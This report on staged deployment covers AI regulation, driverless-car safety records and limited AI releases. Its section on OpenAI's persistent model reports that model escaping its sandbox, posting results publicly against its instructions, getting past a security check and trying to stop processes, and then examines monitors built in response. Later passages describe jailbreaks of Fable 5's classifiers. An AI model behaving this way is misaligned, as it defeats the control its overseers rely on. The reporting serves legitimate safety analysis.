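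An example shows the danger of relying on the company's confidence. Suppose society gains 1 if a technology is safe and loses 9 if it is harmful, but the company would bear only 1 of that loss. The company wants to expand if it thinks the technology is more than 50% likely to be safe, while society should want at least 90%, leaving aside the value of learning more. Both start out thinking it is 60% likely to be safe, and a harmful technology has a 50% chance of causing a visible disaster at each stage. The probability that it is safe rises to 75% after one stage without a disaster and 86% after two. The company has good reason to be more confident, but the probability is still too low for society to want it to expand.

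Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and prove that it is the regulator's worst case under many other rules, such as a simple tax. It arises naturally when harms are rare and extreme, because each stage usually passes without harm. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the value of gradual release and reply that learning alone should not reassure anyone, because a little learning can lead to worse results than none.

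Among the rules Koh and Sanguanmoo consider, the adaptive sandbox gives the regulator the best worst-case result. The regulator also never has a reason to abandon it halfway, so companies can expect it to last. But Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that planning for the worst case is not always a good guide to policy, and a firm limit will sometimes delay a technology that the company knows to be safe. The limit also has to follow the regulator's own evidence, which is a good argument for California's reporting rules and for expert staff who can interpret the reports.

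An adjustable limit works less well if the first evidence of harm is a catastrophe. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends rules that change with the evidence as the default for new technologies, but treats extreme risks separately. For those, it suggests that regulators specify the possible disasters and use scenarios to plan for them before any happens.

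### US control of frontier models in 2026

The United States had no comparable system for its most advanced AI models at the start of 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and in June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which companies would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. Participation was to be voluntary, and the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the government could not lawfully have imposed licensing without statutory authority.

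On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but the whole public lost access. The apparent trigger was Amazon's report of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the government for acting after release and without any formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger.

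Access to the models returned in stages. According to *The Once and Future Fable 5*, more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos while the public was still waiting for Fable. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the Commerce Department's order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* cites the episode as evidence that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting a model.

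OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July, according to Adam Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

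Both cases look like staged deployment, with trusted organisations first and the public later. But the government published no standard for the models to meet at each step, so outsiders can't judge whether nineteen days was too long or too short. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could see it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

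There is a reasonable case for letting a government act quickly when a released model turns out to be dangerous, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects to giving the president this power without public rules. An administration could use it to punish a critic or give a favoured company early access. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. California's DMV can suspend a company's permit under published rules, which suggests that such rules need not prevent quick action.

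The framework also leaves out open models, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). It depends on voluntary cooperation, so it was never suited to developers in rival countries. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back, so the government has the least control over the releases where a mistake would be hardest to correct.

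### Who speaks for bystanders?

A company can ask its customers to take part in a test, but it can't ask everyone who will walk past its robots. Legal protections for participants often miss these people. The EU's consent rule, for example, covers participants in a real-world test but not passers-by whom the system affects by accident. In financial sandboxes, too, people outside the arrangement between the firm and the regulator have the least say. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) finds that after a decade, the available evidence shows benefits for participating firms but does not show whether their innovations benefit anyone else.

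Millar and Heppner's proposal to protect people on the street like subjects in a medical trial faces the same difficulty, because getting each person's consent there is impractical. An FDA rule offers a partial answer. Since 1996, it has allowed some trials of emergency treatment on patients who are too ill to consent, provided that researchers consult the local community beforehand, publish their plans and results, and have an independent committee monitor the data. A city could require all of this for a robot trial. However, the FDA rule only allows trials that could directly benefit the patients. A pedestrian gains nothing from a robot delivering someone else's food, which is a reason to accept less risk to pedestrians than to patients.

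Bystanders also need a way to report harm. Pedestrians can't complain in the app as customers can, so a company that counts only customers' complaints will underestimate its failures. California gives some of this role to officials. Police can report traffic violations, and Particle.news says that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and obey electronic orders to keep vehicles away from a scene. But reports of traffic violations miss harms that break no traffic law, such as a robot blocking a ramp that a wheelchair user needs.

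With language models, bystanders are harder to identify. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may never have used or heard of the model. A government can act for them, and the June order was partly an attempt to do so. But patients can't check whether a secret framework protects them, and patients abroad have no vote in the country that decides. Koh and Sanguanmoo avoid this problem in their model by assuming that the regulator wants what society wants.

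Representation means little unless someone outside the company can stop the deployment. The Chicago residents who petitioned for a pause could at least see the robots on their pavements and ask the city to act, but someone whose medical records leak through an AI agent may never learn that there was a trial.

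## What have driverless cars shown?

Driverless cars provide the fullest public record of staged deployment in a setting where mistakes can kill. Waymo and Tesla have taken opposite approaches to collecting data. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars with nobody at the wheel in a limited number of places and adds more over time. Tesla sells driver assistance across whole countries, keeps its customers responsible for the driving, and hopes to remove the human driver later.

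### Two ways to collect driving data

Waymo's approach depends on tight operating limits. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that detailed maps help the company check a new area faster, so even its first passengers there can ride without a driver. The cars use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A separate onboard system checks each path the driving software proposes against traffic law and physical limits, and can block it.

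Within those limits, Waymo runs a data flywheel on millions of miles of driving a week. Software called the Critic picks out poor driving, and riders and local people report more. Other software labels the records. Waymo then retrains its models and tests the result in simulation before a safety review. The company warns that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all build on one underlying model. If that model misunderstands a situation, all three could therefore miss the problem.

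The last of Waymo's ten lessons is that supervised driving can't replace driverless operation. The company calls the plan to reach full autonomy by improving driver assistance a "false summit". A person at the wheel may correct for an unusual situation without noticing, so the records never show what the car would have done. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets this as a rebuke to Tesla, though Waymo doesn't name it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) adds that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, because it has a long head start in driverless miles.

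The argument for Tesla is that its data is more varied than Waymo's. Tesla trains its "Full Self-Driving" software on data from customers' cars, according to Electrek, and those customers drive in snow and in small towns that Waymo has not reached. When customers take over the driving, they also provide corrections for training, and an attentive customer prevents harm while the software is still learning. Tesla's supporters expect it to quickly overtake Waymo once its software can handle unfamiliar places. Electrek sees no clear evidence of this yet.

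Supervision also makes it hard to tell how close Tesla is to driverless operation. Suppose a supervised car crashes once in 5 million miles, and its driver prevents 99 of every 100 crashes the software would have caused. Without the driver, the car would crash once in 50,000 miles. If the driver prevented only 9 in 10, it would crash once in 500,000 miles. The supervised crash rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which car is ready to drive alone.

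Waymo also used safety drivers for most of its early miles. The two companies disagree mainly about who should supervise the software and where. A trained employee on a few mapped streets will probably watch more carefully than a customer on a daily commute, but a company can't afford to put employees in millions of cars.

### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places:

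| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The reduction is largest at intersections, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. It is much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. In some of those 88, another driver probably ran into the Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

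To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road being compared, which exclude freeways. They count the vehicles in crashes instead of the crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

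Next, the researchers adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8.

The last step applies only to the injury benchmark. Federal researchers estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to include them. This is the easiest step to dispute, because the estimate is national and reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, but Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison has no such correction and shows an 82% reduction.

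The comparison adjusts for location but not time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's main cities also get little snow, so its record there can't be used to predict winter driving elsewhere. Some Waymo cars travel empty between passengers, which leaves fewer people inside to injure, but this can't explain why only 7 crashes injured pedestrians when 93 were expected.

The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that also used a somewhat stricter standard, drivers of recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than the stricter standard, so the safety equipment in newer cars explains little of the difference.

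Outsiders can check much of this work. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, the company publishes its data for other researchers to download, and journals have reviewed the method. But Waymo staff wrote the main papers, and the mileage figures also come from Waymo. The company quotes David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety praising its openness, though his praise does not confirm the results. The case that Waymo has fewer injury crashes on city streets is still strong, because only a very large error would reverse that result.

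The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test allows no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare death rates. It cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on the simulator and cover only crashes that human drivers had.

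### Have more miles made the cars safer?

If the flywheel makes Waymo's driving steadily safer, its safety advantage over human drivers should grow as it drives more miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues measured that advantage at 7.1 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, and again at 56.7 million in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The third row of the table gives Waymo's current figure.

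| Rider-only miles | Through | Injury crashes compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | October 2023 | 85% lower |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | Significantly lower overall, 96% lower at intersections |
| 271.3 million | June 2026 | 82% lower overall, 96% lower at intersections |

Waymo's safety advantage has hardly changed, even though it has driven 38 times as far. The early figure rests on about three injury crashes where the benchmark predicted 20, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 56% to 97%. The current figure rests on about 180 crashes, which narrows the range to roughly 79–85%. The extra miles have made the estimate much more precise without showing that Waymo became safer.

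Waymo's injury rate rose over this period, from 0.41 to 0.67 per million miles. The benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, so the higher rate does not mean the software got worse. A change in the mix of streets may explain much of the rise in both. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets Waymo uses, but only 1.95 on those in Phoenix. The early comparison covered three cities, and Waymo has since added Austin and Atlanta. Waymo also began adjusting the benchmark for location after the first paper, so part of the benchmark's rise may come from the change in method.

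Waymo's rate of airbag crashes may have fallen further below the benchmark over time. A worked example on its safety page uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, which is 71% below the benchmark, compared with 82% below it now. But this is a single example from a page about statistics, and the same changes in cities and methods could affect the comparison.

A cleaner test would run the old and new software on the same streets during the same months. Even Waymo would struggle to drive enough miles for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in injury crashes, it would need about 530 million miles with each version. It could detect a halving with about 70 million miles each, but it would probably have replaced both versions before reaching that distance. Waymo pools all its software releases in its main comparison partly because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics.

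The software may have improved a lot even though the percentage stayed flat. Software that was 85% better than human drivers in 2023 may have needed large improvements to stay 82% better in busier places. Waymo's record is good evidence that a company can expand a deployment on city streets without losing its safety advantage, but weak evidence that each extra mile makes the next one safer.

### What can Tesla's miles be compared with?

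On 2 December 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that the service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and now has more than 1,300, according to a tracking website. Tesla reached 10 million miles much faster than Waymo, which took ten years, but it did not say how many of those miles had a human supervisor.

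Electrek reported in August that Tesla had confirmed only 380,000 unsupervised miles after a year of service, about what Waymo drives in a day. Either Tesla's unsupervised driving grew very quickly in the following months, or most of the 10 million miles were supervised.

Even a perfect record over 380,000 miles would be weak evidence of safety. By Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and have a 29% chance of having none. Ten million unsupervised miles would be much more useful, because human drivers would have about 32 injury crashes, while a robotaxi service as safe as Waymo's would have about five.

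Tesla has to report robotaxi crashes under the same federal order as Waymo. By autumn 2025, it had reported about seven in Austin over roughly 250,000 miles, all with an employee on board. The order covers even minor contact, so this count isn't comparable with counts of human crashes from police records. It also reflects the combined performance of the software and the employee, not the software alone. Tesla had the written descriptions in those reports withheld as confidential, so readers could not tell who was at fault or whether the employee had stepped in.

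Tesla also publishes crash rates for customers who use its driver assistance. These rates cover driving shared between a person and a machine, often on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. They may help a customer decide whether to use the feature, but they can't be fairly compared with Waymo's rider-only record. For a fair comparison, Tesla would have to publish its unsupervised miles by city and every crash that occurred during them. Until then, its record doesn't confirm or refute Waymo's claim about the false summit.

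### Cruise in October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was once Waymo's main rival. In *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, strangecosmos puts Cruise's 2023 fleet at 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona. That August, a California commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. At the DMV's request, Cruise halved its active fleet in the city, to 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

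On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was designed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Halving the fleet had made a failure like this less likely, and city speeds limited the force of the first impact. But restrictions on how many cars run, and where, do little to limit how badly a single car can injure someone. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, so the routine could have worked many times before a crash in which it was dangerous.

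Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the staff had relied on a video to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it. The DMV said it had seen only the first part of the video and learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the danger to the public and the misleading account.

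Two days later, Cruise halted driverless service in every city. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after a crash of this kind. The chief executive resigned and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later paid federal penalties of $1.5 million and $500,000 over its incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

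The crash alone did not prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. Cruise's cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles, and at Waymo's current benchmark for San Francisco, human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance. The DMV still had good reason to act. A regulator that approves each stage relies heavily on what the company reports, and it can't judge the next stage if the company leaves out the worst part of an accident. Cruise could withdraw its cars in days and fix the software in weeks, but it never restored its previous service.

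### Waymo and school buses

In 2025 a Waymo software update introduced a fault that earlier versions had not shown. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how this feature came into conflict with the stopping rule after Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' behavior. The release was dated 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while children could still be crossing.

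The first known case came on 22 September. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus and down its far side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports of the Atlanta incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It noted that earlier cases were likely because Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week.

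Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. That is about one for every 1.2 million miles, which helps explain why a gradual rollout could miss the problem. If Waymo had put the faulty update in 5% of its cars for two weeks, those cars would have driven about 200,000 miles, with only a 15% chance of a citation. Tests with a school bus could have exposed the fault much sooner, if some of them also made the car appear to be blocking the bus.

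Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and asked Waymo not to operate near schools when students were arriving or leaving. On 24 November Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had complied. The district said that Waymo had refused, and that at least five violations had come after the software update, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, although the cars already had the new software.

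The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reports that Austin had documented 23 by late January and that Atlanta's schools had asked for the same pause in service. One case had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, the worker in Michigan answered "No" and the car drove past. Retraining the software on the autumn's failures could not have prevented that mistake, because the software had stopped the car and requested help. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the behaviour is common, but it still puts children at risk.

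Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's recall did not fully address its school bus violations. The NTSB began investigating another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If so, later changes may have worked, though violations can occur without citations.

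Waymo's staged deployment helped contain part of the problem. The company owned every affected car, so it could update the whole fleet in twelve days, and it reported no collisions from the fault. The cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians also kept working as they passed the buses. (In January a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries, but that was a separate kind of accident. Both federal agencies are investigating it.) The geographic limits did not help, because the faulty release ran in several cities at once. Waymo could have reduced the danger simply by avoiding streets near schools for a few hours a day while it worked on a fix. It would have lost some rides and some data on the situation that needed work, but the children at the bus stops had not agreed to supply that data.

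### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025, and by November 2026 it offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo's comparison of its injury figures with those of human drivers covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the freeway rides were. Waymo says it does not yet have enough freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Freeway construction zones combine high speed with temporary signs and cones, and workers may be standing in the road.

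In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway work zones, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports. It also paused its freeway service, according to Miller (2026), in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*. The service later resumed, but in mid-November California's DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

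*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped using freeways throughout the United States and filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a fix. The other followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing the fix for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

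Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, but this is weak evidence of safety. Even 13 entries without a collision would leave a 95% upper bound of about 21% on the chance that the next entry ends in a crash. California acted before any injury was reported and barred Waymo only from the type of road where the problem occurred, so the company could keep carrying passengers on the city streets where its record is strong.

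## What have AI companies learned from limited releases?

AI companies publish nothing comparable to Waymo's crash rates. Their reports on limited releases usually describe particular failures and what the companies changed afterwards, but seldom give the number of tasks or users involved. The reports are still useful because they describe problems that testing missed and what happened as access widened.

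### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, in February 2019. It held back the full version because it feared malicious use, and published the model's weights in four steps over nine months:

- **February:** a version with 124 million parameters, or individual weights.
- **May:** 355 million parameters, with samples of text from all four versions to help researchers train people and software to detect machine-written text.
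- **August:** 774 million parameters, with a report on the release so far.
- **November:** the full model, with 1.5 billion.

Each version was roughly two to three times the size of the one before. Because OpenAI published the weights, the only control it had left was to withhold the next version.

OpenAI also based each decision on evidence from a weaker model than the one it was about to release. If nobody misused the smallest version, that might have been because its writing was too poor to fool anyone, which would be little reassurance about a version twelve times as large. The delay did give researchers time to work on detection before the best version was available.

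Many academic researchers thought the caution was unnecessary. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some critics called the fears overblown and others suspected a publicity stunt.

### GPT-3 and the misuse nobody expected

OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From June 2020 it gave developers access over the internet, starting with a private beta. It reviewed what they planned to build and capped how much they could use the model, so that it could detect and stop misuse.

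OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread propaganda under false identities. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these uses, and others were more common than it expected.

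OpenAI misjudged how people would misuse GPT-3 when it limited the length of the model's answers. It set the limits because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts that boost misleading content might be the greater danger. Laboratory tests of how well GPT-3 wrote propaganda could not have shown what customers would choose to write.

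OpenAI's reports of misuse are weaker evidence of how common each kind was. A spammer who generates the same advertisement thousands of times is easier to catch than a competent propaganda group that tries to look like an ordinary customer, so OpenAI would have caught more spam even if both were equally common. It also didn't break down the cases or give its total number of customers, and it acknowledged that it might still be missing some kinds of incident.

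OpenAI found that academic benchmarks often did not reflect the risks it saw in use, so it built its own software for detecting forbidden content and its own tests. It ended the waiting list once it felt more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, but it did not publish a detection rate to support that confidence.

### A persistent model inside OpenAI

By 2026 OpenAI was also using limited releases with its own staff. It let a limited group of employees use, under monitoring, a model built to work alone for very long periods. In about May, OpenAI announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. On 20 July, it reported that the model had behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not caught.

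When this model met a restriction, it often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it, whereas earlier models usually gave up. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public website. The general instructions for the task called for a public post, but the model had also been told to report only inside the company. In another case it deliberately got past a security check that had blocked it.

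OpenAI quickly took down the public post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite its method. The leak was harmless because the post contained a useful technique, but if it had contained a customer's private data, OpenAI would have had just as little chance of retrieving that data.

The company paused access and made four changes before restoring it:

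- It built new evaluations from the incidents, so that the tests resembled long real tasks more closely.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them over long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole history of a task and can pause the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

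The monitor addresses a weakness in approving actions one at a time. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer files, summarise them and post to a public help forum. Each action is acceptable on its own, but doing all three in a row could publish a customer's details. A check on single actions would let this through, but a monitor that sees the whole sequence might stop it.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It did not publish the number of tasks or the detection rate before or after the changes. Even catching all of 20 unwanted actions would not rule out a miss rate of 10%.

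The replay has other limits. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the monitor might have had nothing to catch in a run without trouble. The tasks were also the kind that had prompted the new safeguards, so they are a poor test of how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. The severity ratings also depend on OpenAI's judgement. One action rated low was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command failed only because it timed out.

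OpenAI then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention, but it did not report how many tasks the model had done in that time. It also said it had been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less, but it did not give a false alarm rate. That rate matters because the user decides whether to continue after an alert, and people who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the alerts.

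The report is much better evidence of the problem than of the repair, because one incident is enough to prove that a set of tests has a gap, but it takes many trials to show that the gap has closed.

### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic limited its release, mainly to give defenders access before attackers had anything similar. On 7 April 2026, the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

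Mythos found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code five million times without catching the error. By the 3/n rule, five million trials without a failure would suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but these tests evidently could not detect this flaw.

In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

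The main lesson Anthropic drew was that finding flaws had become easy, while checking, reporting and repairing them had not. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up. Its public dashboard for open-source software shows the backlog on 2 November, counting findings by Mythos and other Claude models:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
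|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

According to Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some patches come without a public notice, so the true share may be higher. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, so those may include false alarms.

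Delays in patching are dangerous because attackers can also learn from a published flaw. In one test, Mythos wrote an attack on an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average, and users still have to install the patch after that.

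Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, since they would help attackers. To partly address the concern about trust, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later reveals the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint, although a match does not prove that the flaw was serious.

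Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the published records about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202.

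The gap in severity fits Anthropic's own figures from May. By then, outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved the rating. Mythos therefore seems good at finding real flaws but prone to exaggerating their severity. Even so, several thousand confirmed flaws are strong evidence that the model is useful to defenders.

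### How access to Mythos widened

Anthropic widened access to Mythos in several ways over the next six months:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Defensive security work |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 | Safeguards block risky topics |
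| 21 August | Business customers of a code-scanning product | Users get findings and suggested patches, not the model |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass verification | Three tiers with different permissions |

The public release was the largest step, and Glasswing provided little evidence about its main danger, criminal misuse. Anthropic had chosen its partners because they wanted to protect software, so their good conduct could not show what criminals would do with the model. GPT-3's private beta was more informative about misuse because some of its users wanted to misuse the model.

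Anthropic's case for the public release therefore depended on its safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had strong enough safeguards. A week later, it judged its safeguards ready and released Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, and pass them to a less capable model.

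To test the classifiers, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. That is very little testing compared with public use, where 10,000 people each spending an hour trying to break the safeguards would put in about ten times as much effort.

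Anthropic had also planned to introduce new safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model first. This is a sensible approach because a failure would do less damage and the company could still learn how often the classifiers block innocent requests. But criminals have less reason to attack a weaker model's safeguards, so the trial was likely to underestimate how hard people would try to get past Fable's.

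The bypass that Amazon researchers found, which prompted the June export controls, became known within three days of the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those findings are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get from other models.

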